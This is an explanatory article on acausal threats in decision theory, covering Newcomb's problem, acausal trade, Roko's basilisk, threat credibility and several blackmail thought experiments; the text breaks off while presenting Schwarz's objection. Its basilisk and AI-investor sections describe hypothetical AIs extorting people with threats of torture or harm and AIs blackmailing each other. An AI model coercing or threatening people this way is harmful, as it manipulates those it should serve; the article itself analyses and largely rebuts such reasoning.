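# Acausal threats when a rival could gain the same control

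## What is an acausal threat?

An acausal threat is a conditional harm meant to influence someone who never receives a message about it. An ordinary threat needs a message, such as a ransom note that a family reads before deciding whether to pay. In an acausal threat, the target works out by reasoning alone that the threatener would predict a refusal and punish it, so the target may comply. The threatener may be too far away for any signal to arrive, or may not exist yet.

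The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. It builds on older puzzles about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Much of the direct argument about these threats has taken place on internet forums, especially LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

### Choices linked without a signal

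The best-known of these puzzles is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it with the usual payoffs. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes, or box B alone. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time forecast the agent's choice, and she put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take box B alone. She has since left, and nothing can now change what the boxes hold.

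Whatever is in box B, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so taking both looks obviously right. Yet nearly everyone who takes both leaves with only $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate about either kind of chooser, those who take box B alone average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. One-boxers come out ahead on average whenever her accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so a very faint link between choice and prediction is enough when the prize is a thousand times the $1,000 given up.

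A clearer example is two copies of one program playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The table below shows the row player's payoffs, which Yudkowsky and Soares use for a person and her perfect psychological twin.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
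| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The copies sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. But if both run the same deterministic code on the same input, they make the same move, so the game can only end with a million each or a thousand each.

Agents can be acausally linked without being exact copies. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code, including FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots can cooperate even when their code differs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, printing their answers at the same moment. Neither has any causal effect on the other, but neither can treat its own move as independent of the other's. A FairBot cooperates only after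 proving that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates. Simulation can create a similar link. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a computer first simulates two AI agents playing the game, and the real agents choose after seeing how the simulated ones behaved. The simulated agents face the same kind of situation as the real ones, so an agent has reason to doubt whether it is real or simulated.

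Acausal dependence here means a link between two agents' choices that exists because one predicts, simulates or resembles the other, not because a signal passes between them. It is narrower than correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate a closely related idea, which they call "subjunctive dependence", with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because both compute the same sum. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and the second would still be pink if the first had been green.

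### What each decision theory holds fixed

Nobody disputes that the twins' moves match, but people disagree about whether an agent should take the match into account when it chooses. The main decision theories differ in what an agent should hold fixed while it compares its options.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would cause. The agent holds fixed everything the act doesn't causally affect, including the probability q that box B is full. Taking box B alone is then worth q times $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both whatever the value of q. For the same reason, the agent and its twin both defect, and each gets $1,000.

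An agent following evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what it should expect on learning that it had performed the act. It holds fixed only what it already knows and updates its estimates of everything else. Taking box B alone would be good news about the contents, so the agent does that, and it cooperates with its twin. The smoking lesion case poses a difficulty for this theory. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In the standard version, an evidential agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, although refraining doesn't protect it from anything. Some defenders of the theory have refined it so that the agent smokes.

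Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, tells an agent to treat its choice as the output of a decision procedure and to ask which output would be best. The agent varies that output together with everything that depends on it, such as the twin's move or the predictor's forecast, and holds fixed whatever is merely correlated with it, such as the lesion. It therefore takes only box B, cooperates with its twin, and smokes. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai developed, is closely related. Its agent picks a whole policy, a rule from observations to actions, and does not revise it after making observations. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to state their theory in terms of policies. The effect is clearest when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills box B only for agents who would leave box A behind on seeing both full. Their agent sees the million and the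 extra $1,000, and still takes only the million.

Functional decision theory requires reasoning about logical impossibilities, and its proposers acknowledge that there is no satisfactory general account of how to do this. Asking "what if this procedure had returned something else?" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 came to some other number. How two agents' choices depend on each other seems clear enough for twins, but it is much less clear when the other agent is a stranger in the far future who may or may not have modelled you correctly.

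### From a trade to a threat

If acausal dependence can support cooperation between twins, it may also support a bargain between strangers. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they can't communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. They may be too far apart for light ever to travel between them, or one may live in the other's future. They need not be alike or want the same things.

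In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch accepts that two parties with no causal channel between them might have something of value to offer each other, but he disagrees with a standard account of how they would trade. In that account, civilization A cares about animal welfare, and civilization B, which is out of A's reach, cares about beautiful paperclips. Each simulates the other and finds that it would reciprocate, so A makes some paperclips and B gives some animals happy lives. Critch thinks that proofs and written arguments about the other party would be more efficient than simulations, and that norms many civilizations could agree on matter more than one-to-one deals.

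Suppose making the paperclips loses A one unit of value, and the happy animals are worth five units to A. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B exists and will help the animals if and only if A makes the paperclips, the expected return is 1.5 units and the trade is worthwhile. At 10%, the expected return is only half a unit, so the trade is not worthwhile. A has to estimate the chance that B's help depends on the paperclips as well as the chance that B exists, because A has no reason to make paperclips if B would help the animals anyway or would never help them.

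The obvious worry is that A could count on B's help and then make nothing. LessWrong's answer is that a partner good enough to predict A would predict the cheating too. That depends on how good the prediction is, and nobody has shown that any two agents have ever made such a deal. *Acausal trade*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines such trade as a "speculative" form of cooperation.

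In an acausal threat, B would inflict something A hates if A does not make paperclips, rather than give A something it values if A does. Each side still predicts the other, and still no message passes between them. But A would now be better off if B had never had any hope of influencing it.

A threat is a harm that the threatener would not inflict if it could not influence the target. Suppose a farmer dams a stream to water his own fields. This harms his neighbour downstream but is not a threat, because the farmer would build the dam whatever the neighbour did. If the farmer had no use for the water and would build the dam only because the neighbour might pay him not to, he would be making a threat.

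*Extortion and trade negotiations* spells out much the same thing as a ranking of outcomes. The table uses made-up payoffs that satisfy its conditions.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat (the default) | 0 | 0 |
| Target complies | +5 | −3 |
| Target refuses, threatener holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −2 | −10 |

Compliance is the threatener's best outcome, which is why he makes the threat, but it leaves the target worse off than the default. Punishment leaves both worse off than the default. A buyer who says he will walk away from a deal is not making this kind of threat, because walking away only returns the seller to where she started.

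A threat is weakest in the bottom row, where the target has already refused and the threatener loses two units by punishing. Ellsberg (1968) observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off and may even be irrational, which gives threats a built-in implausibility. Carrying out a threat after a refusal is called follow-through.

The definition depends on the default, which can be hard to identify. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* points out that once a threat or a bargain has taken place, the default is a world that did not happen, and the payoffs alone do not reveal what it would have been. If the default is wrongly taken to be a world where your car is blown up, leaving the car alone looks like a gift. The default is even harder to identify in the acausal case, because the target has to infer both the threat and the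 world without it.

### Roko's basilisk

Most of the debate about acausal threats uses one example. In July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko described a future superintelligent AI with benevolent aims. It acts on what Yudkowsky had called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the goals people would settle on if their values could mature. The Alignment Forum wiki page *Roko's basilisk* quotes the central passage of Roko's post and reconstructs the reasoning.

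Such an AI would want to come into existence as early as possible, and people alive in 2010 could speed that up. The AI cannot send them a message, but Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or its prospects) and had not given all of their disposable income to reducing them. The demand is for money, and the threat is punishment, which most retellings describe as torture. For the threat to work, someone in 2010 must predict what the AI will do, and the AI, much later, must work out how that person would respond to the prospect of punishment. Roko thought that people who had considered the argument were the most likely targets, because they were better able to predict the AI's behavior. The argument is called a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely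 hearing it was supposedly dangerous.

The wiki page also gives a version without the futurism. Alice lives before Bob but has read his source code, which does things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. If she is certain that Bob will one day run, knowing his code seems to have the same effect as a message from him. The threat would fail, however, if Bob were a causal decision theorist. He would see that punishing Alice could not change a choice she had already made, and she could tell from his code that he would reason this way.

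This is a thought experiment, and most of those who discussed it at the time thought it failed. Bensinger (2015) points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI able to reason in this way; he was not asking anyone to obey one. Other LessWrong users rejected the argument both as a reason to support such work and as a reason to oppose it. Much of the later publicity concerned Yudkowsky's decision to ban the topic from the site. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that a future agent would gain nothing by following through on the threat, and that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough about such an agent to become its victim even if they tried. Critch, who has proved theorems bearing on acausal trade, believes that the subject contains no powerful hazard that survives careful reasoning. He attributes the distress it has caused some people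 mostly to how others have framed it.

Those replies, like Roko's scenario, involve one threatener and one target. But a donation that makes one AI more likely to shape the future makes other outcomes less likely, and in some of those a different agent with different aims may be in control. That agent loses if the donor complies and gains if the donor refuses. If it can predict the donor as well as Roko's AI can, it seems to have the same reason to make a threat, with the opposite demand. Does an acausal threat still give its target a reason to comply when a rival stands to gain what the threatener would lose?

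## What would make such a threat credible?

A target has little reason to comply unless it expects the threatener to follow through, and following through usually leaves the threatener worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, by Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing large-scale future suffering, illustrates this with an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

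| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice leaves the button alone | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice makes the last decision. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button only costs her $500, so if she cares only about her money, she won't press it. Bob can work this out, so he refuses. Alice can predict his refusal, so she has nothing to gain by threatening him. But if Bob were certain that she would press the button if he refused, he would be choosing between $9,000 and nothing, and he would pay.

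Game theorists call a set of strategies subgame perfect if no player could do better by changing course at any point in the game, including points the players never reach. Alice's threat fails this test because she would do better to change course once Bob refused.

Bob doesn't need to be certain that Alice will press the button. He would lose $1,000 by paying and risk losing $10,000 by refusing, so on average he does better by paying if he thinks the chance that she will press it is above 10%. Suppose Alice could bind herself in advance to press the button if he refused. She would gain $1,000 if he paid and lose $500 if he didn't, so binding herself is worthwhile if the chance of his paying is above one in three.

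### How ordinary threateners get people to believe them

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their own choices. Alice could wire the button to go off at noon unless the money has arrived. If Bob knows about the wiring, the threat is credible even if she would prefer not to carry it out after he refuses.

She could also rely on her reputation. If she plans to threaten other people later, carrying out this threat may be worth the $500 because they will be more likely to believe her. Or Bob's refusal might make her so angry that she would happily spend $500 to ruin him, in which case her threat is credible without any wiring.

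Baumann lists the size of the stakes among several other factors that affect whether extortion works. Extortion works best when the threatener has much more to gain than to lose, the target would save much less by refusing than it would lose if punished, and the punishment hurts the target far more than the threatener. Alice's threat does well on all three. She could gain $1,000 and lose $500. By refusing instead of paying, Bob would end up $1,000 better off if she backed down and $9,000 worse off if she didn't. Pressing the button would also cost him twenty times what it would cost her.

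Reputation can hurt both of them. A threatener who follows through may frighten people, but those people may also stop trading with her. A target who pays may attract more threats, so giving in can cost much more than $1,000. If paying would cost Bob $5,000 in the long run, he should pay only if he thinks Alice is more than 50% likely to press the button.

The target may also be able to retaliate. In Baumann's example, Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500 instead of $500. She should then commit to the threat only if the chance that he pays is above about 71%.

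An acausal threatener can't use most of these methods. A future AI can't show someone in 2010 how it has wired the button. A threatener can sometimes prove it is serious by carrying out part of the threat, but Baumann points out that this doesn't work if it can only act in the distant future. Following through might impress the AI's own contemporaries, but the people it wanted to influence in 2010 would never see it. The target also can't retaliate, because the agent doesn't exist yet. The threatener's remaining source of credibility is the way it makes decisions. If it has a settled policy of punishing refusal, a target might be able to infer that policy by reasoning alone.

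### A model of blackmail between two programs

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* shows how a policy could have the same effect as a visible commitment. It describes a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, as Armstrong understood it. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 units of utility if it became public. The Baron wants the Countess to give him 10 units to keep quiet.

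The Baron has four tactics, each specifying what he will do if the Countess pays and what he will do if she doesn't. He considers each in turn, assuming that she knows he has adopted it and will respond in whatever way is best for her.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best response | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Keep quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
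| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Not a word | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blackmail | Keep quiet | Reveal | Pay | +10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail because it gives him the highest payoff. His target pays, and the affair stays secret. How badly the revelation would hurt him doesn't matter, because he never has to carry out the threat. Armstrong adds that the Baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace. But this assumes the Baron is sure she will pay. If he isn't, he could gain 10 units or lose 100, so the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of her paying is above about 91%.

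The Baron and the Countess are also in different positions, since she must treat his tactic as a fixed fact that she can't influence, and he must know that she does. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", and two agents cannot both have it over each other. Armstrong notes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has it too, since she can make the contents of the box depend on what the chooser does, while the chooser can only take her rule as given.

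The first commenter asked what would stop the Countess from having already committed never to pay. Another answered that whoever commits first wins. A third objected that an agent's source code already determines what it will do, so it never commits at any particular moment.

Baumann sees no obvious answer, even for agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The target might be the kind of agent that refuses to give in, and the threatener would foresee this and not make the threat. He finds it just as plausible that the threatener would verifiably commit to carrying out the threat, and that the target would foresee this and give in.

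### What has to be true without communication

In Armstrong's formal version, the Baron and the Countess exchange source code. The people Roko had in mind have nothing like that. For an acausal threat to give its target a reason to comply, all of the following have to be true:

- The threatener can model this particular target well enough to estimate how she would respond to the prospect of punishment.
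- The target can model the threatener well enough to know what it demands and that it would punish a refusal.
- Whether the threatener punishes her depends on what she actually does.
- Following through is a better policy for the threatener than not following through, once it counts everyone the policy would influence.

The target has reason to comply only if she thinks doing so would make punishment sufficiently less likely. Suppose she would lose 1 unit by complying and 10 by being punished. Complying is then worthwhile only if it lowers her chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. If the threatener punishes 60% of those who refuse and 55% of those who comply, she should refuse, even though she will probably be punished. A threatener that punishes people based on a poor guess about what they are like, rather than on what they do, gives them no reason to comply. If she would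 lose 1,000 units by being punished, a reduction of just over 0.1 percentage points would be enough, so a very severe punishment could matter even if it depended only weakly on whether she complied.

Whether carrying out a threat is a good policy depends partly on the threatener's decision theory. A causal decision theorist has no reason to punish a choice that has already been made, so its targets might be able to ignore its threats. Baumann adds that such an agent would still give in to someone else's threat if that threat were credible enough.

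Yudkowsky didn't think this objection was enough. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for people who find the subject distressing, quotes his 2014 statement on Roko's basilisk. He wrote that many people reject the idea that two rational agents must always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that most of their reasons would also undermine this objection to the basilisk. An agent that chooses whole policies might punish someone long after punishment could do any good, if having that policy made other people comply. Yudkowsky therefore added another objection, which doesn't rely on causal decision theory.

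### Why pretending would be cheaper

A threatener benefits when targets believe it will punish them, but it gains nothing from the punishment itself. It would like everyone to believe the threat without having to spend resources punishing those who refuse anyway. Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which you would most like the other player to cooperate because she expects you to cooperate, while you actually defect. For the threatener, defecting means not torturing anyone.

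As an illustration, using the stakes from Alice's button, suppose an AI gains $1,000 from each person who complies and spends $500 on each person it punishes. Suppose also that 50 out of 100 people would comply whether it really punishes or only seems likely to. The AI ends up with $25,000 if it punishes the other 50 and $50,000 if it doesn't, so it is better off only pretending it will punish them.

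Now suppose people can sometimes tell whether an AI would really punish them or is only pretending. Fifty would comply with an AI that really punishes, but only 20 with one that pretends. Punishing still leaves the AI with $25,000, but pretending now brings in only $20,000. With these figures, punishing is the better policy if fewer than 25 people would comply with a pretender. The AI has a reason to follow through only if people's willingness to comply depends on whether it really would.

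If a target can't tell an AI that would punish her from one that is bluffing, a real policy of punishing has no effect on what she does. She complies if she believes the threat and refuses if she doesn't, whether or not the AI would carry it out. She can work this out too, which gives her little reason to believe the threat.

Yudkowsky thinks that two AIs might overcome this obstacle in a prisoner's dilemma if they knew a great deal about each other and both badly wanted to cooperate. He doubts that a human could. He also asks why anyone would make the effort, since it would only give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

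*Worrying less about acausal extortion* makes the same point in terms of computing power. Making a specific, conditional deal with a hypothetical AI requires simulating it in enough detail, not just imagining it. The post's author doesn't know how much computing power that would take, but would want at least "a planet-sized brain" before trying. It might take much less if, as Critch suggests, distant agents would reason about each other with short proofs instead of simulations. But a proof needs premises about how the other agent makes decisions, and nobody in 2010 could have had reliable ones about an AI that didn't exist yet.

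### Could a rough prediction be enough?

Someone who takes acausal threats seriously might reply that the target doesn't need a detailed model of the threatener. In Newcomb's problem, people take only box B without knowing how the predictor works. With the usual payoffs, the predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time for their reasoning to work. If such a weak correlation is enough there, perhaps it is enough for a threat too.

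The comparison with Newcomb's problem works quite well for the threatener's predictions, because a future AI wouldn't need to predict everyone perfectly for its policy to be worthwhile. It is less convincing about what the target knows. The chooser in Newcomb's problem may not know how the predictor makes her forecasts, but he knows her track record and her rule for filling box B, and the problem stipulates that she follows that rule. The target of an acausal threat has no track record to look at, has to guess the rule, and has to consider that the threatener could save resources by breaking it. Newcomb's problem would be much less persuasive if the chooser had only imagined the predictor and knew that she would rather keep the million.

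Another version of the reply is that the target only has to understand the part of the AI's reasoning that bears on the threat. You may be unable to predict any of a strong chess program's moves and still be confident that it will give up a pawn more readily than a queen. Similarly, you might predict that a superintelligent AI would rather exist than not, without understanding much else about it. That seems fair for the AI's goals. But from the same rough model you would also predict that the AI would rather not waste resources, so you couldn't tell whether it would punish or only pretend to.

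A more careful version supposes that the target and the AI both work through the same short argument. If the argument shows that punishing is the better policy, both will reach that conclusion. The target's belief would then depend on what the AI would do, much as two calculators give the same answer because they compute the same sum. This would avoid the problem of pretence, because the AI could reject the argument only if the target had been wrong to accept it.

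The target can't easily know whether her argument is the same as the AI's. The AI might consider things she never thought of, such as a better use for the resources or how other powerful agents would react. Someone who estimates that 6288 + 1048 is about 7,300 knows roughly what a calculator will show, but not whether the last digit is odd or even. If the AI's decision depends on a detail the target left out, her conclusion isn't linked to that decision, even if she happens to be right. Nobody has shown that the decision is simple enough for a human's rough version of the argument to settle it.

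The AI might also not benefit from being much better at prediction than its target. Baumann mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If a person really would refuse whatever happened, the AI could predict that, but she would have no way to check whether the AI really would punish her.

### Does the threatener exist?

A more basic objection, common on LessWrong, is that the target has no good reason to think the threatener exists. For example, an AI on Earth might suspect that a superintelligence in another universe is running a trillion copies of it and will torture any copy that disobeys. If the AI is right, it is almost certainly one of the copies, so perhaps it should obey. But it is unclear how the AI could know that the superintelligence exists or what it wants.

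The superintelligence can't convey its threat by sending a message to its copies of the AI on Earth. The original can't receive one, so any copy that did would know it wasn't the original and would no longer be in the same situation. The AI on Earth therefore has to come up with the threatener, the demand and the punishment by itself. It could assume that every possible being exists somewhere, but some of those beings would want it to do the opposite.

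Roko's AI is less remote than this. It would be built on the same planet as its targets, perhaps within their lifetimes, and people have ordinary reasons to expect that someone will build very powerful AI. It could also read what people wrote online to find out who had heard of the threat and what they did about it.

Some critics doubt that this makes the threat any more reasonable. One asked whether it could be rational to punish a copy of a past person because the original had imagined that such a copy might exist. Horosphere, a LessWrong user who took the basilisk seriously, replied that the logical link between the target and the AI could still justify the punishment even though both belong to the same causal world.

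The shared history makes some of the conditions easier to meet. An AI with good records could model the target fairly well, and it could look up what she really did and make the punishment depend on that. But the records only carry information forward in time, so she can't use them to learn about the AI.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a future AI will be able to punish her, and that one in a thousand such AIs would punish people for not having helped. Her chance of facing an AI that could and would carry out the punishment is then 0.05%. Both figures are invented. She can use progress in AI to estimate the chance that a powerful one will exist, but she can learn very little from it about whether such an AI would spend resources on punishing people for what they did before it was built.

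These objections mostly concern human targets. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was still "pretty worried" about what would happen after AI is developed. An AI might have good evidence that another AI exists, and if it could read the other's source code, it might be able to tell whether a threat was real. But Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

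## Should the target give in to a lone threatener?

Even if a target is certain that the threatener exists and knows that the harm will follow automatically unless he pays, it can be a mistake to be the kind of agent who pays. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call mechanical blackmail.

A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that would publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends him a letter telling him so. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he would pay on receiving the letter. Her predictions are always right.

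| What happens | Target | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | $0 | $0 |
| Letter arrives, target pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Letter arrives, target refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

The program carries out this blackmailer's threat for her, so the only open question is what the target should do.

### Three responses to the same letter

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine three agents who receive the letter. Carl follows causal decision theory, Eve follows evidential decision theory, and Fiona follows functional decision theory.

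Carl treats anything his choice doesn't cause as fixed, including the fact that the program is already running. He will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so he pays.

Given that the letter has come, Eve compares the outcomes she should expect from paying and from refusing. She gets the same two figures as Carl and also pays. In Newcomb's problem, her choice gave her evidence about what was in a closed box, but here she already knows that the program is running, so her choice can't give her evidence about that.

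Fiona asks what would have happened if her decision procedure had given a different answer to a letter like this one. The blackmailer predicts that answer and sends the letter only if it is "pay". Paying would therefore cost her $1,000, and refusing would cost her nothing. She refuses, so the blackmailer never writes to her.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Fiona uses the letter in her hand to tell which situation she has to give an answer for, even though she may seem to be ignoring it. She doesn't treat its arrival as fixed while she compares her answers, since her answer affects whether it arrives.

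The case for refusing is that a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone she knows won't pay. Carl and Eve both see this, and would spend money beforehand on a way to bind themselves to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that causal decision theory recommends building machines that refuse, although it recommends paying once the demand has arrived. They think an agent should choose between whole policies, such as "always pay" and "never pay", and then follow the best one. In mechanical blackmail, always paying costs $1,000 and never paying costs nothing.

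Refusing has the same weakness as Alice's threat to press her button, because once the letter has arrived, the target would do better to pay. If it is foolish for a threatener to carry out a threat that leaves them worse off just because having that policy would have been useful, it seems equally foolish for a target to make themselves worse off by refusing for the same reason. Someone who uses this reason to defend either choice can't easily dismiss it as a defense of the other.

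### A letter that threatens nothing

Carl and Eve both pay the mechanical blackmailer, but they respond differently to a letter that is worded to make refusing look like bad news. In XOR blackmail, an agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

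- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she won't pay.

The letter explains this rule. If Eve receives it, she reasons that paying would mean her house is fine, while refusing would mean it has termites. She would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. She pays even if she knows exactly how she makes decisions, so the refinement that lets some evidential agents smoke in the smoking lesion case doesn't help her.

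Carl and Fiona both refuse. Whether the house has termites doesn't depend on what either of them does or on what their decision procedures would recommend, so paying would only lose them $1,000.

Soares and Fallenstein's version of the case shows how expensive Eve's policy can be. An AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An investor that always refuses loses $0.6 million on average. One that always pays receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, 99.6% of the time, and loses $100.2 million on average.

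The predictor doesn't cause the termites or the scandal, so this is not really a threat. But someone worried about a future AI could make Eve's mistake and obey the AI because they associate obedience with safety, even if it would treat them the same way whatever they did.

### When a promise to refuse comes too late

Carl could protect himself from the mechanical blackmailer by binding himself before she made her prediction, but Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case shows why this might not be enough.

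A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. He could release a virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system paid him $100 million. He is cautious, so he will release it only if he is confident that the system would pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. He knows this and allows for it in his prediction.

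A causal system holds the researcher's prediction fixed when it compares its options, because he is studying its old code, which nothing it does now can change. It may therefore see no reason to rewrite itself, even though it seems obvious that it should.

| Researcher's prediction from the old code | System rewrites itself | System stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| It will refuse | $0 | $0 |
| It will pay | −$150 million | −$100 million |

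If the researcher expects a refusal, it makes no difference whether the system rewrites itself. If he expects payment, rewriting itself costs the system $50 million. The system therefore leaves itself unchanged. The researcher works out from the old code that it will reason this way, so he releases the virus and collects his $100 million.

If the system were certain that he expected payment, it would spend as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite. If it thought there was a 50% chance that he did, the rewrite would cost it $25 million on average, so the system would spend almost that much to avoid it.

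The researcher is working out what the system's old code would do when offered this same chance to rewrite itself, so his prediction will match what the system does. A functional system therefore expects him to leave it alone if it rewrites itself and expects to lose $100 million if it doesn't, so it rewrites itself.

An earlier chance to rewrite itself wouldn't have helped the causal system. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it would decline the chance even before the researcher had obtained its code, because he reasons about the code it started with, and no later rewrite can change that. However much it improved itself, it would still be vulnerable to anyone who had its original code. To solve this, the agent has to choose between policies and also recognise that its own decision and the prediction made from its old code come from the same reasoning.

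An acausal threatener could be in much the same position as the researcher. It might model a target from things she wrote years before she heard of acausal threats. If she reasons causally, she may see no point in resolving to refuse now, because the evidence about her already exists. She would be overlooking that a good model of her earlier self would also predict what she would resolve to do later.

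### How accurate must the blackmailer be?

Fiona never has to carry out her refusal if the blackmailer is always right. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. Someone who always refuses then receives the letter 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a payer loses. So Fiona refuses, even though she knows on reading the letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

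They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. That appears to be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%, which would make paying cheaper.

To find where the answer changes, suppose the blackmailer is right with probability r, whether the target is a payer or a refuser. A payer receives the letter with probability r and loses $1,000 when it comes. A refuser receives it with probability 1 − r and loses $1,000,000.

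| Blackmailer's accuracy | Average cost of always paying | Average cost of always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 | $100,000 |
| 99% | $990 | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $999 | $1,000 |
| 99.95% | $999.50 | $500 |
| 99.99% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $0 |

The two costs are equal when r is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9001%, so refusing costs less only if the blackmailer makes fewer than one mistake in 1,001 predictions. If she makes mistakes only about refusers, as in the paper's example, the limit is one in 1,000.

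Refusing blackmail requires a far more accurate predictor than taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where an accuracy of 50.05% was enough. If the blackmailer were only as accurate as the usual Newcomb predictor, who is right 99% of the time, Fiona would pay. Whether functional decision theory recommends refusing a threat therefore depends on how well the threatener can tell who would refuse.

Whether the target should give in also depends on how large the demand is compared with the harm. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures of a $100 million demand and $150 million in harm, refusing is cheaper if the researcher is more than 60% accurate. A blackmailer who demands very little but threatens something terrible is much harder to refuse. If she asked for $1 instead of $1,000, refusing would be cheaper only if she made less than about one mistake in a million.

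Refusing is riskier when most other targets would pay, because the blackmailer can then make more mistakes and still profit. Each time she mistakenly writes to a refuser, she and the refuser both lose $1,000,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that she considers many targets and sends a letter to everyone who would pay. If half would pay, she profits only if she mistakenly writes to fewer than 0.1% of the refusers. Refusing is also cheaper than paying below that error rate, so any blackmailer accurate enough to profit would be accurate enough for refusal to be the better policy. But if 90% would pay, she could profit while writing to up to 0.9% of the refusers. At that rate, a refuser would lose $9,000 on average, so it would be better to pay.

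Refusal is even less reliable when the punishment costs the threatener little. Suppose Alice gains $1,000 from each person who pays, and pressing her button costs her $500. If half of her targets would pay and she had bound herself to press the button whenever someone refused, she would profit even if she threatened everyone without trying to predict their choices. Each refuser would lose $10,000. Alice could save $500 for each refuser she identified and left alone, but if half her targets are refusers, checking everyone is worthwhile only if it costs less than $250 per person. A reputation for refusing protects a target from this version of Alice only if she finds out about it.

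### What if the letter has already arrived?

Refusing may be a good policy, but that may not persuade someone who has already received a blackmail letter. Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, raises this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would keep it secret. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody else.

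Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He argues that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" because you have already received the letter, even if people who refuse rarely get one.

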